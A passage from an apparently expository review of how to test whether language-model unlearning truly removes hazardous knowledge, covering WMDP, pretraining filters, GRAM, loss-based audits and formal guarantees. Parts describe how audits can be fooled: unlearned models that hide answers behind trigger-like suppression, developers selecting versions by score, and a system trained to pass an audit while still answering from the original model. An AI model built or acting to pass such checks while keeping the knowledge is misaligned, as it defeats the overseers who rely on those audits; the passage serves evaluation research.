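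Scoring answer texts finds some hidden knowledge that scoring answer letters misses, but this result shows that it can also miss some. Before the correction, these models ranked the right answer first less than half the time, so a majority test would have counted them as having forgotten.

In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also made the correct answers rank first again. This is weaker evidence than getting the same result by cancelling a shift because restoring old weights, unlike cancelling a shift, puts back some information from the original model.

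The account describes two ways the methods hid answers. In the first, cybersecurity text in the prompt acts like a backdoor trigger, setting off activity that disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on letters worked this way. In the second, which covers gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seems to form about halfway through the network and is then outweighed near the output. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or by hundreds with TAR. The second pattern resembles Kaleem's models with frozen lower blocks, where the logit lens found the birth city in the middle layers, although no blocks were frozen here.

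A companion study gives a harmless example of what losing a fact might look like instead. After the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, rather than García Márquez. The model still had information that narrowed down the answer, and it gave the remaining name that best fit that information.

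### Why the ranking can survive

A model's loss on the correct answer can rise steeply while its top-ranked answer stays the same. The table shows this with an invented question about the village where the potter Wenna Dask fired her pots. Each answer is one token, and the figures are surprisals in bits.

| Answer | Before unlearning | All answers suppressed | Correct answer suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
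| Hallowmere (correct) | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Stanbeck | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Orrinford | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| Pellwick | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 82% | 82% | 1.8% |

In the last two columns, the correct answer has become 512 times less probable, so a test of absolute loss gives them the same result. But in the first of these columns, every answer's surprisal has risen by 9 bits, and Hallowmere is still by far the most probable. As with the truth ratio, a rise shared by all the answers doesn't change how they compare.

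Unlearning on WMDP will probably produce something like the middle case. Kaleem's methods trained directly against the true birth cities, whereas WMDP's methods train on documents about the topic, and the model answers the exam questions afterwards. The wrong options are usually terms from the same field as the right one, so training that makes the whole field improbable should raise the surprisal of all four options.

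A model could become less likely to produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to follow such a phrase with an answer. In an experiment in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), unlearning the French capital also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

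RMU, which pushes one layer's activations towards a random vector, can have a similar effect for a different reason. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, shows theoretically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its tokens. In the simplest case, all the raw scores at the output are divided by T. If one token was r times as probable as another, it's now r^(1/T) times as probable. With T = 4, odds of 100 to 1 fall to about 3 to 1, but the same token is still the more probable one. Its probability may drop much further than those odds, because the rest of the vocabulary gains probability.

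The last column shows a case where a relative test fails. The correct answer is over-suppressed, so it ranks last and an examiner would find no sign of knowledge. Over many questions, accuracy would fall well below 25%, which an auditor should treat as a warning rather than an especially good result.

### Pretraining without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues supplied a model trained on little or none of the relevant text, which these comparisons lack. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were an annealing stage, which uses a larger share of instructive and specialist text. They trained one model on all the data and the others after filtering out documents related to the biology that WMDP tests.

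The first filtering step flagged documents that used at least two key terms from a list that a language model had drawn from the 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strong filter skipped this review and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on filtered data saw a little of it more than once.

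O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology questions. Filtering lowered cloze accuracy to about chance, with no apparent loss on general knowledge or common sense. In the letter format, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text.

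Circuit breaking therefore looks slightly more thorough than filtering when models answer with a letter, but less thorough on cloze questions. This fits the pattern in the cybersecurity models. A filtered model, which was never trained on text about the subject, can still compare four listed options and rule out unlikely ones. A circuit-broken model, whose activations are scrambled, handles such a prompt badly but may still assign the lowest surprisal to the text of the right answer.

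The chance-level cloze scores also partly make up for the missing baseline in the Fellows study. They suggest that shortcuts help little when the prompt doesn't list the options, so a model that ranks correct texts first much more often than chance probably has some relevant knowledge. The comparison is loose because it applies a result from biology to cybersecurity, and from one set of models to another.

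### How the filtered models held up

Further training revealed a much clearer difference between the two kinds of model. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on up to about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed biology. The filtered models resisted recovering the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with any of the added safeguards.

Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was a better test of removal, because that text was unrelated to the biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The circuit-broken models couldn't have learned the answers from unrelated articles, so they must still have had that knowledge. The filtered models were the control, and their scores didn't change, so the extra training didn't simply make models better at exams.

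Another experiment distinguished missing facts from an inability to handle the subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. High surprisal in a model with circuit breaking is therefore weak evidence about what it has stored, because the model does badly on the topic regardless.

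One failed experiment casts doubt on WMDP as a test of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers to make them wrong, hoping that false information would make the true facts harder to learn later. Training the filtered models on these documents often raised their biology scores. Because the documents were wrong throughout, they couldn't have taught the right answers. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, part of any gain on WMDP after further training may come from familiarity rather than from facts that had stayed in the weights.

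O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could study unlearning with them. Someone could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare its loss with a filtered model's. But the strong filter removed a lot of harmless biology, because it excluded any document that used at least two listed terms. The filtered model's loss on a hazardous fact may therefore be higher than it would be if only the hazardous documents were gone. Hazardous documents that the filter missed would lower the loss. Filtering also doesn't remove what a model could infer from ordinary science.

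### Knowledge in a removable part

Pretraining a separate model for every combination of subjects would cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to get the effect of filtering from a single run. One way is to confine knowledge of a subject to certain weights during pretraining, then delete those weights. In December 2025, Anthropic reported work from its Fellows Program on a method of this kind, called selective gradient masking. The researchers judged the removal of biology knowledge by loss, on models with up to 254 million parameters. They reported that restoring the removed ability took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning. This is evidence that the method removes knowledge more thoroughly than older methods, but it doesn't show how close the result is to a model that never had the knowledge.

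Models of this size would probably score close to chance on WMDP with or without knowledge of the biology, since O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model is 27 times larger and scored only 50%. Loss can still show a difference between models when a test is too hard for all of them.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to larger models. AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, which presented it as an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both good and harmful uses). The method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to each layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology neurons are active and always learn from the text, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards should leave a model that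 knows little virology.

Their main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialist code. They measured average surprisal on held-out text from each subject. The general text included scientific papers prepared in the same way as the sensitive ones, so that a difference in loss would reflect the subject rather than the format.

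### From loss to training compute

Roland and colleagues convert loss into what they call a compute ratio. They record how a baseline model's loss on a subject falls as it trains on all the data, then find the point at which it had the same loss as the model under test:

compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

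A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

A small change in loss can make a large difference to this ratio. Suppose the baseline's loss in nats per token is 2 + 0.5 × s^(−0.3), where s is the fraction of training completed, so that it finishes at 2.5. A model with a loss of 2.62 then has a ratio of about 0.5, and one with a loss of 3.0 has a ratio of about 0.1. An increase of only 0.12 nats per token, or 0.17 bits, therefore roughly halves the ratio from 1. That is not much more than the 0.12 bits that losing the clockmaker's name added to the leaflet's average.

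Roland and colleagues describe the ideal ratio on a removed subject as zero, but by the definition of unlearning, the target is the ratio of a model that was never taught the subject. In an experiment with children's stories, they divided the stories by topic and trained small models with some topics left out. On stories about a deadline, a model that had never trained on the topic still had a compute ratio of 0.65, because most of what makes such a story predictable appears in all the other stories too. GRAM with the topic switched off scored 0.61. Both models would fail against a target of zero, but GRAM is within 0.04 of the correct baseline.

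With the real subjects, switching off GRAM's neurons removed about as much as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline's. Roland and colleagues then trained each model briefly on a small sample of the removed subject. The filtered models and GRAM recovered little, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, recovered almost to the level of the baseline that had trained on everything. The filtered models had never been taught the subject, so giving them the same extra training provided a control that many relearning tests lack.

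Anthropic's popular article on GRAM, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, however, those weights had a 50% chance of being updated on each sensitive batch. The part of the network that remains after deletion has therefore learned from some virology text. Its average loss and slow relearning suggest that it kept little, but an average over whole papers could easily hide knowledge of a few specific facts.

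Filtering isn't a perfect reference either. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the filter let unlabelled sensitive documents through, and GRAM had a much lower compute ratio on the removed subjects than filtering did. An auditor who used that filtered model as the baseline for a model never taught those subjects would have set the expected loss too low.

### Larger models and real tasks

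Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the removed subject. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, the compute ratio on virology fell as the models grew, so larger models were further behind a baseline of their own size. Larger models also closed less of that gap when retrained on virology.

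Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at virology, the removed subject. Models trained without the virology papers improve with size, but more slowly than the baseline. The 50-million-parameter model could therefore pass a fixed loss threshold that the 5-billion-parameter model fails, even if both had the same documents removed.

It is also unclear how much practical ability a given compute ratio corresponds to. Anthropic acknowledges that the evaluations measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Ivanov's finding that capability can rise at a fixed loss is one reason to distinguish the two. Another is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on cloze questions but above chance when choosing a lettered answer. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge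 that no method could separate them cleanly.

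## Could a loss test ever certify removal?

Whether a loss test can certify removal depends on what a pass means. A test is necessary if every model without the knowledge passes it, so a model that fails must still have the knowledge. A test is sufficient if only models without the knowledge pass it, so a pass shows that the knowledge is gone. A certificate is stronger still, because it comes with stated assumptions and a known chance of error, and outsiders can rely on it even if they don't trust the developer.

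Passing a loss test can be a necessary condition for removal if the baseline is right. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show how easily even this limited use can fail. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 texts, treated 200 of those texts as deletion requests, and trained reference models on the other 800. They then compared each model's loss on the deleted texts with its loss on texts outside the fine-tuning set, adjusting for how difficult the base model found each text. The reference models were fine-tuned on neither set, so their AUROC should be near 0.5. Both scored 0.47 on scientific abstracts, but they scored 0.12 and 0.26 on books, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

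The deleted books and the comparison books came from different populations. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison books with unused texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the Qwen reference's score moved from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this correction after seeing the problem, and for only one of the two models. Like Yang and Yeung, they recommend running a retrained reference through a test before relying on the test.

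### Why a pass doesn't prove absence

The argument that no loss test is sufficient has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A loss test sees only finitely many outputs.
2. A model that holds the knowledge can match a never-taught model on all of those outputs.
3. Therefore, matching a never-taught model on the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

A loss test can't certify removal, because an auditor can score only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. If every model without the hazardous knowledge must pass the test, then a model that was never taught it passes, and so does any model with the same outputs on the scored prompts, even one that still has the knowledge.

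The premise about matching is the one that needs evidence. It requires only that such a model can exist, not that ordinary unlearning would produce one. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which copied a never-taught model's outputs almost exactly but still relearned Korean much faster, makes the premise plausible. More directly, models with intact knowledge passed Yang and Yeung's full set of output-only checks in 12 of 45 cells. Yang and Yeung caution against reading this as a general failure rate, because the cells cluster in a few model families that behave differently.

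Yang and Yeung call this a finite-query impossibility argument. They don't prove it formally, and they limit it to black-box tests that have no retrained reference and must work for any model. They leave open whether an auditor could certify removal by inspecting the weights, knowing how the developer trained the model, considering only certain methods, or choosing queries at random.

One advantage of random queries is that the developer can't tailor the model to them if the auditor draws them after receiving the model. If the model leaks a fact on 0.1% of the prompts in a large pool, the chance that 3,000 random draws all miss the leak is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no leak in 3,000 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate over that pool is below about 0.1%.

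Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that unlearning should aim for statistical guarantees on outputs instead of similarity to a retrained model. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee not to reveal it, over one that never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. Such a guarantee may well be more useful when a company serves a model only through its own interface. But it certifies suppression over a stated range of prompts, not removal. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts outside that range, or someone with the weights who trains the model further.

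Outputs can also fail to reveal a deletion that did happen. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 small non-language models to study the deletion of single training examples. They deleted each example by retraining, so they knew the deletions were real, but many didn't show up in the models' predictions. In one experiment, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the test also used hidden activations.

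They also derive a limit on how finely a fixed set of measurements can distinguish deletions. Suppose an auditor has n examples and gives each one a score that is a weighted sum of the same d measurements. Each score should be at least a when its own example has gone, and at most b in size when another has gone instead. With ρ = b/a, the number of measurements must satisfy

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

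For 1,000 examples, the auditor needs at least 91 measurements if the scores respond ten times as strongly to the right deletion as to any other. Requests that cover several examples are harder to audit. If a request covers two people, a score that responds to the deletion of only one of them will look correct in every comparison with models that keep both.

### Screening ordinary methods

Developers don't normally build models to deceive an auditor, so a test may be useful even if a developer could cheat it. Yang and Yeung describe their test as one for "methods-as-produced", meaning models that come out of an unlearning method without being tuned to pass it. The test rejected the original model, which still knew the facts, in every cell and almost always accepted a retrained reference, but it often passed models whose knowledge they had deliberately hidden. It is therefore useful for catching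 ordinary methods that failed, but a pass is much weaker evidence of removal.

Yang and Yeung also use "certificate" more narrowly than most readers would expect, to mean a rule for choosing, from a given pool of unlearned models, the one closest to a retrained model. They say it certifies nothing about a model in isolation, and they make no claim about privacy or the right to erasure. To apply the rule, the evaluator must have the original model and the forget set and be able to train the candidates. Whoever made the candidates must not have known about the rule.

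The rule can also return "uncertified", as it did in 30 of the 45 cells. This option matters for inferable facts, because the identifiability theorem implies that never-learned probes may not give the right loss level for them.

Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a fixed benchmark supports only the claim that the model did well on that benchmark. They are responding to the view that such a benchmark is good enough in practice because broader testing is expensive. In their view, no empirical test can certify that information is inaccessible, but the evidence gets stronger as more routes to the information fail. A loss test covers one such route for each wording and language it scores.

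### When the score becomes the target

The case for screening gets weaker once developers use the screen to choose their models. A developer has to pick an unlearning method, a learning rate and a stopping point, and will prefer the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions retain exactly the same amount of knowledge, but each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The best-scoring version will be the one with the most favourable error, so even without any cheating it will look, on average, about 1.9 nats better than it is.

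Yang and Yeung's results suggest that real errors of this kind can be larger. In the 15 cells where their revised rules certified at least one candidate, they also picked the candidate whose predictions were closest to the retrained reference's on the training wordings. On held-out paraphrases, these picks were 5.17 nats from the reference on average, a factor of about 175 in probability, compared with 0.80 nats for the candidates chosen by the revised rules. They acknowledge that the second figure partly reflects the rules' use of held-out paraphrases.

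Choosing by a single score can also favour broken models. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of gradient ascent, combined with training on retained texts. Four brought the average AUROC into the passing range of 0.45 to 0.55, but all four ruined the models, raising perplexity on the retained texts by a factor of between 13 and 49 million.

To catch this, they also measure how far unlearning moved the loss compared with retraining:

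targeted shift = (loss after unlearning − original loss) / (loss after retraining − original loss)

The shift must be at least 0.5 on the deleted texts and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retained texts. In both cases, it is divided by the change that retraining causes on the deleted texts. Perplexity on retained and new texts may rise by at most 10%. A routine update that deleted nothing produced a shift of 0.13 on the paper abstracts, so a small shift isn't evidence of deletion.

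On the paper abstracts, the retrained Llama models met every condition in all three runs. None of the settings tested for three unlearning methods did. One setting of gradient ascent met the shift and perplexity conditions on average over three runs, but only one of those runs met both, and none passed the AUROC test. An average over several runs can therefore meet both conditions when most of the individual runs don't.

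Training directly on the score creates a further problem. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that methods based on NPO move probability from the forgotten answer to related wordings. In its examples from TOFU, the standard measures fell almost to zero, which suggested success, but the models' responses did not support that conclusion. In an extreme case, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) trained models on the log-probability gap that their audit measures. Their paper, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, reports near-perfect audit scores for a system whose answers come from the original model.

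According to Yoon and colleagues, scoring models by their failed answers creates a feedback loop across the field, in which "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable blocking of answers. They note that several later papers used TOFU without its retrained reference model and checked only whether the unlearned model still gave the answers.

A partial remedy is to hide some test questions from the developer. Yang and Yeung scored their final set of wordings only once and plan to publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that lets others check that they chose the wordings in advance. This protection ends once a developer sees the results and adjusts the model.

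### What formal guarantees promise

Certified unlearning offers the kind of guarantee that a loss test cannot. Let S be any set of possible models. The method must satisfy

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. A small ε means that the two distributions are close, and δ allows for a small chance of failure.

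Any test divides models into those it flags and those it doesn't, so the inequality applies to every test, including probes and relearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test that flags 5% of retrained models can flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones.

The same inequality shows what a loss test can contribute. When δ is zero, it gives

ε ≥ ln(share of unlearned models flagged / share of retrained models flagged)

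If a loss test flags 90% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones, ε is at least 2.9, and a developer who promised 0.1 has broken the promise. If it flags 5% of both, the lower bound is zero, but the true ε may still be large because another test might distinguish the two groups.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use this logic to check unlearning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, and on Shakespeare's text. In each run, they randomly split batches of data into two halves. The model trains on one half and then unlearns it, and never trains on the other. The auditor then uses the unlearned model to guess which half each batch came from. Guessing right more often than chance gives a lower bound on ε.

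Methods with a formal guarantee produced very small bounds on ε. Methods without one, including gradient ascent and further training on retained data, often produced bounds above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection in practice. Sarmasarkar and colleagues present their audit as a way to falsify claims, since a small bound is consistent with a guarantee but doesn't prove it.

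### Why they don't carry over to large language models

Most of the proofs assume that training is much simpler than it is for a language model. Many assume that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training with and without a few examples ends at nearby points. Others assume a single best solution, but a large neural network has many good solutions, and training can end at any of them.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite only a few methods that don't rely on these assumptions. One of them, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains on the retained data from there. But its formal analysis covers only training in which every step uses the whole dataset, which would be impractical with trillions of tokens.

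Differential privacy can also provide a guarantee, by adding noise during training so that no single example can affect the model much. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that a deployed model trained without the noise can't gain this guarantee later. The noise also makes models less useful, particularly when the training data is large and varied.

Some unlearning guarantees are so strong that no process can meet them and still produce a good model faster than retraining would. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers guarantees that must hold whatever model the process starts from, even one with random weights. The process must then give almost the same results from random weights as from a trained model. If it could turn the trained model into a good unlearned model in fewer steps than the fastest retraining method,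 it could also turn random weights into a good model in that many steps. It would then be a retraining method faster than the fastest one, which is a contradiction.

Yang and Yeung conclude that existing formal guarantees don't transfer to language models in which unlearning can change all the weights. The guarantees also require a list of everything in the forget set, and no such list exists for hazardous knowledge.

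A developer can plan for exact deletion by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their outputs. To fulfill a deletion request, the developer then retrains only one of these models, which takes less compute than retraining on all the data. However, the combined system usually performs worse than one model trained on everything.

With this approach, outsiders need to verify the training process. Under one proposal, the developer publishes a log of the weights and data used at each step, which auditors can check by repeating some of the steps. Xue and colleagues warn that a developer could swap entries in such a log and still pass. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs make forgery harder, but they require a lot of extra computation. A loss test has no direct role in these proofs, which concern the data used in training rather than the model's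 outputs.

Alkhatib and colleagues object to formal guarantees because small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour. In the model f(x) = abx, for example, changing b by a small amount c changes the output by acx, which can be very large if a is large. This is a good objection to methods that measure only the distance between weights, but it doesn't apply to the inequality above, which also covers tests of behaviour. Their other objection is harder to answer. A retrained model may still produce the unwanted output, so even a perfect guarantee of similarity to it wouldn't rule that output out.

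### What developers should report

Kaleem recommends reporting the log-probability of the forgotten answers relative to a matched model that never learned them. He also asks for at least one measure of the model's activations and one of how readily it relearns, and warns that these two may disagree, as they did in his experiments. A developer shouldn't stop unlearning just because probe accuracy has fallen to chance. He also wants researchers to report whether a method ever reached the required levels of forgetting and usefulness, since reporting only its best trade-off can hide a failure to reach them.

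Lizzo and Heck add that researchers who claim a model has forgotten something should list the ways they tried to recover the information, such as paraphrases, translations and further training. Given the effects of selection, readers also need to know how many versions the developer tried and whether the developer used the reported score to choose between them.

Claims about individual records need particular care. Gulati and Wunder used the change in each text's loss to identify which texts retraining had deleted. This measure and one based on gradients did best, with AUROCs above 0.99 in every comparison. But if only one text in 101 had been deleted, they project that only 37% to 79% of the texts these measures flagged would be deleted ones. At that rate, a detector that catches 99% of deleted texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will make about one wrong flag for every correct one.

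Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. As Gulati and Wunder note, the article doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains of that data, so it sets no loss threshold for developers to meet.
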